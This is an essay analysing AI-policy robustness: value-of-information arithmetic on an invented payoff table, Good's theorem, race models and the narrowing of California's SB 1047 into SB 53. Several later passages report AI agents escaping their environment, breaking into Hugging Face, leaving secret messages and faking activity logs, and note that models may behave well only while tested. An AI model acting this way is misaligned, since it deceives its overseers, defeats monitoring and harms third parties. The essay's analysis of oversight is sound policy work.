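- Within ten years, someone may well develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
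- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such large military and civilian uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until transformative AI exists.

They reject leaving AI to the market because transformative AI could be as important militarily as nuclear weapons, which few people would let private individuals buy. They also reject detailed rules written in advance, because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for instance, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

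| Measure | What Winter and Bullock propose |
|---|---|
| Transparency and reporting | Companies publish non-sensitive information and send sensitive details to a federal agency. Auditors later check both the companies' safety plans and their compliance. |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report serious dangers to the government even if nobody has broken a law. |
| Information sharing | Agencies, allied governments and companies set up secure channels before an emergency. |
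| Evaluations | Congress gives the US testing centre a legal basis, more money and a wider mandate, and governments subsidise independent evaluators. |
| Hiring | Governments pay more, recruit faster and keep a reserve of private-sector experts. |
| Flexible rules | Regulators, rather than legislators, define which models a law covers. |
| Security | The government writes voluntary standards for protecting model weights and ties grants and contracts to them. |
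| State laws | Congress overrides state AI laws only after it has decided on a federal approach. |

The first four measures produce information. The others give governments the people, powers or time to use it.

Winter and Bullock think these measures would cost AI companies almost nothing. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The cost to taxpayers could be much higher, since Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They argue that the stakes justify even a 95 percent chance of wasting the money.

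That expected-value argument doesn't show that the policy is scenario-robust. They concede that if AI progress levels off, their measures would be mostly redundant. A modest testing centre that nobody needs would do little harm, but a government that had spent almost without limit would have given up hospitals or tax cuts. A low-cost version of radical optionality therefore has a better claim to robustness than a version with almost unlimited spending.

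A preview version of the essay ended by saying that optimists and pessimists might use the new capacity differently, but "they should agree on building it". It also assumed that AI's benefits would probably outweigh its risks. The final essay omits both, which makes the case easier for a pessimist to accept. It argues that people who want stricter rules should support these measures while continuing to campaign for more. Bullock (2026) similarly argues that someone who favours restrictions should still prefer radical optionality to the status quo.

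Optimists and pessimists agree more on some of the measures than on others. Republican senator Chuck Grassley's bill to protect AI whistleblowers has bipartisan support, and Winter and Bullock say that nobody publicly opposes more testing. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* cites them in support of policies that keep options open and work across many timelines. But accelerationists want federal law to override state laws soon, and Sacks opposed a federal body that would test models before release. Support for testing seems to weaken when a bad result could delay a product.

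### Four objections

Winter and Bullock reply to four objections, one of which is that officials given a new tool will start seeing problems that call for it. They admit this could happen but think elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and they point out that hiring experts and collecting reports doesn't give an agency the power to ban anything.

Another objection is that flexible agencies are less democratic than legislatures. They accept that there is a trade-off, but argue that an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic and undemocratic action in a crisis, such as a hurried national project that takes over AI development.

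They take the danger of government abuse more seriously, so they leave wider emergency powers off their list. In their view, the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic showed how officials could use emergency powers to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

Finally, some writers propose relying mainly on private regulators. Winter and Bullock answer that even these proposals need a competent public office to license and supervise the regulators.

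The reply to the first objection depends on who supervises. One reader commented on Bullock's article that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator that has dealt with AI. The reader doubted that such an agency could still build an expert staff. The reported White House request for informal reports from the US testing centre raises a similar problem. An accelerationist and an ethics advocate could both support an independent evaluator but oppose one that answers to a president they distrust.

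### What is information worth?

The invented payoff table can be used to quantify the benefit. Suppose the government must choose one of the four policies and considers the three scenarios equally likely. Without more information, its best choice is V, a verified ability to halt training, which has an average payoff of 2.33.

If the government could learn the true scenario before choosing, it would pick O (support for open-weight models) in N, V in R, and L (licences for frontier training) in F. These score 5, 2 and 8, an average of 5. Perfect information is therefore worth 5 − 2.33, or 2.67 points.

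Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test points to the true scenario 70 percent of the time and to each of the other two 15 percent of the time. If it points to N, O is the best choice, with an expected value of:

0.7 × 5 + 0.15 × (−2) + 0.15 × (−8) = 2.0

If the test points to R, V is best, at 2.15. If it points to F, L is best, at 5.0. The three results are equally likely, so the average is 3.05, which is 0.72 more than choosing V without a test.

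| How the government chooses | N: slow spread | R: fast progress, rivalry | F: fast progress, alignment hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, without a test | −1 | 2 | 6 | 2.33 |
| After a test that is right 70% of the time | 2.6 | 1.25 | 5.3 | 3.05 |
| With perfect information | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The imperfect test does well on both standards used earlier. Its expected result is positive in every scenario, so on average it does no harm compared with doing nothing. Its largest regret is 2.7, against 6 for V. But its expected result is worse than V's in both R and F. In F, there is a 15 percent chance that the test points to N, which leads the government to back open-weight models and produces a result of −8. A safety advocate who cares mainly about F could reasonably prefer V without a test.

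The gain also disappears if nobody can act on the result. If Congress is deadlocked and will keep V whatever the test shows, the average remains 2.33. A weak test doesn't raise the average either. If it were right only 40 percent of the time and pointed to each wrong scenario 30 percent of the time, V would still be the best choice after every result.

Policy T, which combines publication duties with public evaluation capacity, itself produces information. Its scores of 2, 1 and 1 already include some benefit from better decisions later, so adding the full 0.72 would count part of that benefit twice.

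### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The proof, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out in a few lines, compares two quantities. An agent who chooses now gets the policy with the best average. An agent who waits for a test result gets the average of the best choices, one for each possible result:

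average of the best choices ≥ best of the averages

The agent who waits can ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway, so she can't expect to do worse. She expects to do better if there is any chance the result will change her mind.

The theorem holds whatever the agent believes, which is the strongest reason to expect the camps to agree on gathering information. One of the two people whose forecasts led them to choose O and L gives slow progress an 80 percent chance, and the other gives fast progress with hard alignment a 70 percent chance. Perfect information is worth 2 points to the first and 1.2 to the second, while the imperfect test is worth 0.32 and 0.10. Both would accept a free test, but neither would give up many points for an imperfect one.

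The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its conclusion "clearly false" as people usually state it. The agent must expect to update her beliefs correctly and then act on them, and the test must leave the world as it was. Skyrms illustrates the last condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he lit it earlier to check. Testing whether an AI agent can escape could be a similar mistake if the test gives it an opportunity to do so. OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment in summer 2026.

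Most importantly for politics, the theorem assumes that the agent makes her own decision. Suppose the person who gives F a 70 percent chance has to leave the choice to a government that considers the three scenarios equally likely. Without a test, the government chooses V, which she values at 4.5. With the imperfect test, it sometimes chooses O, and the expected value by her probabilities falls to 4.22. She would be right to oppose the test, because she thinks it will too often reassure officials who should be worried.

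The hammer objection concerns the opposite case, in which a government would do nothing without a warning but would adopt L after one. The same test then causes an expected loss of 0.75 points in N, because it has a 15 percent chance of producing a false alarm that loses 5 points. A camp's support for an evaluation therefore depends partly on whether it trusts the people who will read the results.

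### When rivals share the information

With several parties, free information can leave everyone worse off. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee that free information won't lower an agent's expected utility fails when her actions change the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about, which often happens when rivals respond to one another.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer 1971) shows how this happens in markets. In its example, everyone will have 200 units of corn in one future and 80 in the other, and nobody can grow more or store any. Someone who secretly learned that the good future was coming could trade her claims to corn in the bad future for claims in the good one and end up with 333 units, at other people's expense. If everyone learned it at once, prices would change but everyone would still have 200.

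Public information can do harm. People who would gain or lose from different futures can insure one another while the future is uncertain, but not once they know who will lose. Hirshleifer concluded that cautious people might pay an expert not to reveal the truth before they had traded. AI companies that don't know who will be ahead next year might likewise accept a joint limit on training. An evaluation that revealed a clear leader could give that leader a reason to refuse.

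He thought public information could be useful when people can change what they produce, because knowing the future lets them invest in the right thing. Governments choosing between licences and open models are in that position.

He also warns that people with opposed beliefs can agree to spend too much on information, since each expects it to prove them right. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to stage, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. If several owners are each sure that their own horse will win, and each expects to make $90 by betting on it, they may pay for the race together.

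The two sides of the Asterisk essay both want the public to learn quickly about capability trends. Suppose that a research programme takes 3 points from each of two such camps, and that a camp gains 5 if it is proved right and loses 5 if it is proved wrong. If each is 90 percent sure of being right, each values the programme at 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 − 3 = 1. Both support it, but their combined outcome is −6 whatever the result, so this is another case of spurious unanimity. Information about capability could also improve a government's decisions, so the example doesn't show that the Asterisk proposal is wasteful. But analysts should estimate that benefit separately, and not infer it from both sides wanting the data.

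### Results that speed up a race

Information about capabilities may also affect how carefully developers behave. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches a more mixed result. In its model, states race to deploy a powerful military technology, and an accident could harm all of them. When states learn one another's capabilities, they may compete less if those capabilities are far apart, but may cut safety drastically to win if they are close. Races in which a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory are usually more dangerous.

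Both papers use mathematical models, so they show what could happen under their assumptions, not what American and Chinese developers would do. But they identify a weakness in the claim that information helps in every scenario. In R, a public ranking of the most capable AI models could calm a race with a clear leader but worsen a close one, and nobody would know which effect to expect until they had seen the ranking.

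Legislators could reduce this risk by setting different disclosure rules for different kinds of information. A report on how a company prevents its models from escaping reveals little about who is ahead, and a rival that copies those methods becomes safer. Detailed capability scores reveal much more about who is ahead. Winter and Bullock's division between public transparency and confidential reporting would keep the scores from rival companies, but it would not help if the government receiving them was itself racing.

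### Tests that mislead, and people who disagree about the result

A misaligned model that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over. Both sides of the Asterisk essay expect evaluations to miss misalignment often. Suppose that in F the imperfect test points to N 70 percent of the time and to F only 15 percent, because models hide their behaviour. The results in N and R are as reliable as before. If the government still believes the test is right 70 percent of the time in every scenario, its expected result in F falls from 5.3 to −3.5, and its average falls from 3.05 to 0.12. It would have done far better by choosing V without running the test.

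Good's theorem still holds here, because it assumes that the agent knows how reliable the test is. A government that knew how often the test missed F would put less trust in a reassuring result. The danger comes from trusting a bad test too much, so evaluators should report how often their methods fail as well as what they found.

A benchmark also stops being useful if every new model solves every problem in it, because the scores no longer show which model is more capable or how fast models are improving. The jump in FrontierMath scores with o3 showed how suddenly results can improve. A regulator who needs a year to commission a replacement could spend much of that year without a useful measure.

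Even a reliable result may leave the camps in disagreement. Suppose the test points to F, and both of the people above accept that the test is right 70 percent of the time. The person who began with N at 80 percent now puts N at 59 percent and F at 34 percent. The other raises F from 70 percent to 92 percent. After a second, independent result pointing to F, the first person puts F at 71 percent. A series of results can therefore persuade an honest sceptic, but only if both people agree on how to interpret each result. A sceptic who thinks that such results are equally common in every scenario will learn nothing from them.

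After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026, several heads of AI companies backed a slower pace, while Sacks and Trump still opposed new rules. The attack was public and nobody had to forecast it, but it did not settle what government should do. One person can see such an incident as evidence that alignment is hard, and another can see it as ordinary bad security that a company should fix. More reporting of the same kind might not change either person's mind.

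### Waiting for evidence

Governments may choose the wrong rules if they regulate early, or act too late if they wait. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

The payoff table shows when it is worthwhile for a government to wait for a test result. Suppose that waiting doesn't change the outcome in N or R but worsens it in F, where danger grows quickly. With perfect information, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the outcome in F by less than 8 points, which is everything licences would have achieved there. With the 70 percent test, the loss must be less than 2.15 points. People who disagree about whether to wait may therefore disagree about how good the coming evidence will be, as well as about how fast AI is moving.

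Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should help to produce evidence as well as follow it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, and that calls for more evidence had helped to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. But they too concluded that governments should begin with rules that make AI's risks easier to identify and study. The two papers differ mainly over how much proof a government should demand before it goes beyond such rules.

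A government could adopt V now, keep testing, and switch to L or O when the evidence is good enough. This works only if its first policy is reversible. If it begins with O, which it can't undo, and then learns that it is in F, the information comes too late to be much use. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that a broad ban on state AI rules would be hard to undo if it proved to be a mistake, because Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

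Safety advocates can fairly reply that radical optionality can also have irreversible consequences. If dangerous capabilities appear inside a company within a few months, a government that spent those months hiring experts may have lost the chance to require licences. Winter and Bullock recognise that substantive regulation may become necessary if transformative AI is imminent, but they give no date or threshold for introducing it.

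### Which evidence would tell the scenarios apart?

Some indicators are worth far more than others. The table below assumes that the government learns one fact with certainty and still considers the remaining scenarios equally likely.

| What the government learns | Best choice afterwards | Average result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether progress is slow or fast | O if slow, L if fast | 4.67 | 2.33 |
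| Whether the scenario is F | L if it is, T or O if not | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| Whether the scenario is R | V in either case | 2.33 | 0 |
| The exact scenario | O, V or L | 5 | 2.67 |

With these scores, learning only the speed of progress provides seven-eighths of the value of perfect information. Learning only whether the main danger is rivalry between states provides none, because V is the best choice either way. An agency with a small budget should therefore measure speed first, though different scores could change that order.

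The closest thing to an agreed indicator of speed is the deployment of strong AGI within a decade, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept would count against their view. But this evidence would arrive after the decisions it is supposed to inform.

An earlier sign could come from their dispute with the *AI 2027* side over whether automated research will bring rapid self-improvement. According to Winter and Bullock, engineers at some leading laboratories already report that AI writes a significant majority of the code for the next generation of systems. Both sides can explain that, so it doesn't show which is right. A better indicator would be whether models improve much faster once AI does most of the research, but outsiders can't judge this unless companies disclose how they use AI internally.

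The two sides could make such an indicator more useful by recording their expectations in advance. If one side gave a certain rate of improvement by the end of 2027 a 10 percent chance and the other gave it 70 percent, observing that rate would multiply the odds in favour of the second side by seven. With the forecasts on record, neither side could easily misstate what it had expected. They would still have to agree on what the government should do next, and Bullock can't promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become advanced enough to regulate.

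Indicators also go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, according to Winter and Bullock, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built one of the leading models on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator using training cost to track progress toward dangerous AI would have missed that model.

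## What is lost when a goal is cut back until no camp objects?

SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care, yearly audits and a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. SB 53, the law California passed a year later in its place, dropped these clauses. This is dilution, the removal of a goal's contested parts until no camp objects. Dilution can remove needless burdens, but it can also remove the part that would have made the goal work if AI turned out to be dangerous. The list of endorsements can look the same in both cases.

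### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explained why some governments change policy more easily than others. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, so the only possible changes are those that every veto player prefers to it. Adding another player can shrink this set of changes but never enlarge it, and the set is usually small when the players want very different things. A sponsor whose bill falls outside the set has to rewrite the bill or lose it. If each player asks for the removal of the provisions that hurt it most, the rewritten bill keeps only the provisions that none of them minds.

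In California, only the two houses of the legislature and the governor are veto players in this sense, so a camp can block a bill only by persuading one of them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Senate passed an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI's leaders and eight California members of Congress opposed the bill. None of them could vote on it, but Governor Gavin Newsom had the power to veto it and did.

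The invented payoff table shows how much can depend on one veto. Suppose a bill combines publication duties and public evaluation capacity (T), a verified ability to halt training (V), and licences for frontier training (L), and that their effects are additive. Suppose also that the camp that is 90 percent sure of slow progress has a veto.

| Bill | N: slow spread | R: fast progress, rivalry | F: fast progress, alignment hard | Value to the N camp |
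|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, V and L | −4 | 4 | 15 | −2.65 |
| T and V | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1.4 |
| T alone | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |

The N camp would block the full bill. It would accept a bill with T and V if the only alternative were no bill, but if it can strike out clauses one at a time, it will remove V as well. Removing V gains the camp half a point by its own scoring and lowers the result in F from 7 to 1. The bill therefore loses more than was necessary to win consent. Tsebelis stressed the power of whoever sets the agenda, and here a sponsor who could make a final offer of T and V would save V.

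The two cuts also involve very different trade-offs. Removing L improves the result by 5 points in N but worsens it by 1 in R and 8 in F. Removing V improves it by only 1 point in N and worsens it by 2 in R and 6 in F. If R and F are equally likely, the first cut raises the bill's expected value when slow progress is more than about 47 percent likely, and the second only when it is more than 80 percent likely.

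### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047's supporters had already made concessions before the bill reached the governor. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes a version from March of that year that would have set up a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. The final text instead called for a nine-member board to approve regulations such as the yearly update of the bill's thresholds.

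The table compares that final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with the enacted law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train; anyone who fine-tunes such a model for more than $10 million; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, though most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million |
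| Safety duty | Take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Shutdown | Be able to halt training and every copy the developer controls | None |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026, with a redacted report for the public | None, but large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
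| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, with contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, then 30 percent, where a violation causes harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation |

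Opponents mostly attacked SB 1047 as a whole, so linking a cut to a particular opponent often takes some inference.

The largest cut was the duty of care. Under SB 1047, a developer could follow its own safety plan and still break the law if the plan was careless. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law by ignoring its plan, failing to publish or report required information, or misleading people. The law does not require due care, although its preamble states that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking it. The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 called its underlying concerns "hypothetical". In N they would have been mostly right, because the bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm.

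In R, the duty might have stopped the release of a model that helps people make weapons. It would have mattered more in F, because it covered internal use as well as public release. If a model posed an unreasonable risk, a company could not have used it to automate other research, or for anything else beyond training and evaluating that model. Under SB 53, a large developer instead sends the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

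Critics from the open-model community, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, objected to SB 1047's shutdown requirement, calling it a "kill switch". They feared that developers would stop releasing models they might later have to switch off. But the final text covered only copies under the developer's control, not those running on strangers' computers. The requirement would have been a small burden in N and could have been crucial in F. Developers can already stop their own training runs, as OpenAI did in 2026. The bill would have required them to plan, before training began, when to do so.

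Technology companies have long resisted compulsory audits as burdensome. A draft of SB 53 required audits until lawmakers removed the requirement in September 2025. The lack of a requirement mattered after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Mission Local reports that it limited them to 18 days of events, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had access to unredacted documents and been required to assess the company's internal controls.

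Smaller changes narrowed the law further. The revenue test spares start-ups, as accelerationists wanted, but a laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales would also be exempt from most of the duties. The dropped rules for computing clusters would have created a record of who was renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. This would have been most useful in R, where the customer might be working for a rival state. An engineer outside the safety team now has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of the law, and SB 53 imposes fewer duties that a company could violate.

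### The incident that SB 53 missed

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why it might not have. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, at a minimum bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

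Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition the hardest to meet and were unsure about the deception. METR's report, published after Snow's testimony, gave stronger evidence of deception: the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state might therefore have answered differently a month later, though the catastrophic-risk condition would still have been in doubt.

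SB 1047 would have covered incidents in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or in which technical controls failed critically, without requiring deception or injury. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes it would have covered the attack. He is probably right, but SB 1047 also required that an incident "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that stealing the answers to a test did not increase that risk.

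Even then, a report might have given the state only a few days' extra notice. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The broader definition would have been more useful in May, when OpenAI noticed irregular activity and a warning could have led someone to ask questions before the attack.

### New York's RAISE Act and the White House accord

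New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

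New York went further than California by keeping its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and adding an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. But a short deadline achieves little if few events count as incidents. Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so an event outside that definition isn't covered in any of the three states.

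The heads of AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* lists the signatories as Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google. They voluntarily committed their companies to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

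Brockman and Amodei had funded opposite sides of the midterm campaign, directly or through their companies, and President Trump had rejected Amodei's call to slow down. All three could accept the accord because it bound nobody. It would easily pass the no-harm test, since a company could drop any commitment that became too burdensome in some scenario. But that also means it may achieve least in scenario F, where the commercial pressure to drop commitments would be strongest. The agreement was also narrow, because AI ethics advocates had no part in it.

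Voluntary promises can be useful. According to the preamble to SB 53, publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, though an inconsistent one, before the state required it. A company can also face legal risk if it misleads the public about keeping its promise.

### The case for a narrower law

Newsom had a substantive reason for vetoing SB 1047. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said the bill applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. A huge model that summarises novels would have faced duties that a small model used in a hospital would not. SB 53 kept the size threshold, so it only partly answers this objection. Still, a crude threshold does less harm when it triggers a duty to publish than when it triggers liability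 for an unreasonable risk.

SB 1047 also relied on judgements that nobody knew how to make. It listed factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as how its safety plan compared with those of similar developers. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a company could not have been sure in advance that it was complying. It is easier to judge whether a company has followed its own published framework, and SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty if it hasn't. But a company can lower its exposure by promising little, so it has an incentive to write a vague framework.

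Some features of SB 53 were clear improvements. The state can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, which avoids duplicate paperwork. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk in general, while SB 1047's covered only a developer's safety plan. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that they didn't regret opposing it. Khanna still thought regulation should come from the federal government.

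The best argument for compromise is that after the veto Wiener could no longer choose SB 1047, only accept something weaker or hold out. In F, T is worth 1 point and T and V together are worth 7. If passing T now gives a 50 percent chance that legislators will add V in time, T is worth 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 in F, and holding out for both is better only if it has more than a four-in-seven chance of success. If legislators would never strengthen T, holding out needs only a chance above one in seven. A sponsor therefore has to judge how likely legislators are to strengthen the law, and how soon.

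### Did the weak laws become stronger?

Illinois provides the clearest support for starting small. Its SB 315 uses the same definition of an incident as California's law but also requires independent audits. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, although it had opposed SB 1047, which also required audits. Having California's fairly modest law as a model may have made the audit requirement easier to accept.

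In New York, the blueprint had the opposite effect because it gave the governor a weaker alternative to the bill on her desk. A narrow law can thus raise standards in states that would have done nothing and lower them in states that were about to do more.

In September 2026, California began to restore what it had removed, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting audits needed for compliance with state law. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying industry should not "grade its own homework". But neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation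 Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. Developers have some incentive to hire one, because an audit may reduce their legal liability.

It makes sense to set standards for auditors before making audits compulsory, because an audit is of little use if anyone can call themselves an auditor. SB 1047 would have required the first audits within 16 months of its passage. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed even the new laws because it feared a separate Californian regime, while OpenAI supported them. The state therefore strengthened its rules despite an objection instead of cutting a bill back until nobody objected.

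On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to speed up parts of both laws by about a year. According to Mondaq, the order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". These are versions of the audits and shutdown requirement in a bill he vetoed two years earlier.

It is harder to show that SB 53 caused this. Its supporters expected mandatory reports to give the state evidence for later rules, but the evidence that changed the debate came from an attack that state officials said was outside the law's scope. OpenAI disclosed its role in that attack voluntarily. SB 53 did give people a specific text to amend. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for model conduct that could breach another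 company's security and expose its confidential information.

A weak law can also reduce the pressure for a strong one. When Mission Local asked about the veto, Newsom's spokesperson replied that the question ignored his signing of SB 53, a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". An unnamed former OpenAI employee estimated very roughly that SB 1047 would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. In N, a two-year delay is an inconvenience and may produce better rules. In F, a company might automate its research during those two years. The argument that governments can strengthen a law later therefore depends on slow progress, or at least on a warning that does little damage.

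### Enforcement under SB 53

By mid-November 2026 there was no public sign that California had collected a penalty under SB 53. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The public can't easily check compliance, because incident reports are closed to public records requests and even legislators may receive redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

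California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

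The suit relies on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. News reports of the suit don't mention SB 53. Even if older law already reaches reckless testing and makes a special duty of care unnecessary, as a defender of narrow laws could argue, Bonta had to wait for an attack, open an investigation and issue a subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office says OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions. SB 1047 would have given him incident reports, the unredacted safety plan and the unredacted audit on request.

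The available penalties differ greatly. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The court could count many more violations, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than the money. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation that harmed someone's property would have been at least $10 million for any newly trained model the bill covered. Bonta would still have had to prove that OpenAI breached one of the bill's duties.

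### Which cuts were worth making?

A cut is easy to defend if it helps a lot in one scenario and does little harm in the others. The assessments below are judgements about likely effects, which no one has measured.

| What California removed | What the cut saved if AI spreads slowly | What it cost if progress is fast | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties for developers with low revenue | Legal costs for start-ups | Oversight of rich laboratories with few sales | Mostly sensible, but funding should count as well as revenue |
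| The 72-hour deadline | Rushed reports | Some warning time, though the 24-hour rule covers imminent danger to life | Mostly sensible |
| Incident reports without injury or deception | A few reports a year | Early warning of failing controls | Harmful |
| Compulsory audits | Fees, and poor audits while few auditors were qualified | An outside check on what companies say about themselves | A delay was reasonable, but removal was not |
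| The shutdown requirement | A small expense | A tested way to stop a dangerous model | Harmful |
| The duty of care and release ban | Legal uncertainty and slower releases | The only legal barrier to using a model the developer knows is dangerous | Depends on the forecast |

The duty of care resembles L in the invented table, so people with different forecasts could reasonably disagree about removing it. The shutdown requirement resembles V, and someone would need to be very confident that progress will be slow to think removing it was worth the saving.

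The narrower definition of an incident is the hardest cut to justify. Arnold and Llerena call reporting a basic, low-cost requirement and suggest that laws can cover more kinds of event if the reporting duties are light. They would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. To limit costs, they accept slower deadlines for many incidents and would let companies submit anonymised, combined reports. California could have offered companies those concessions in 2025 and kept the broader definition.

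## Which goals hold up across scenarios but lack the camps' support?

Some goals stall before a legislature can weaken them. These may include preparing to halt frontier training, guarding model weights against foreign spies, and strengthening public defences such as DNA screening and software patching. None has a coalition strong enough to get it enacted or properly funded, and none is as robust as its advocates suggest.

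The table scores them on the same scale as the invented payoff table, where N is slow spread, R is fast progress with rivalry and F is fast progress with hard alignment. The scores for weight security and public defences are also invented. Regret is measured against the best score among the four original policies in each scenario, which is 5 in N, 2 in R and 8 in F.

| Goal | N | R | F | Largest regret |
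|---|---|---|---|---|
| V: a verified ability to halt training | −1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Weight security without outside inspectors | −1 | 2 | −3 | 11 |
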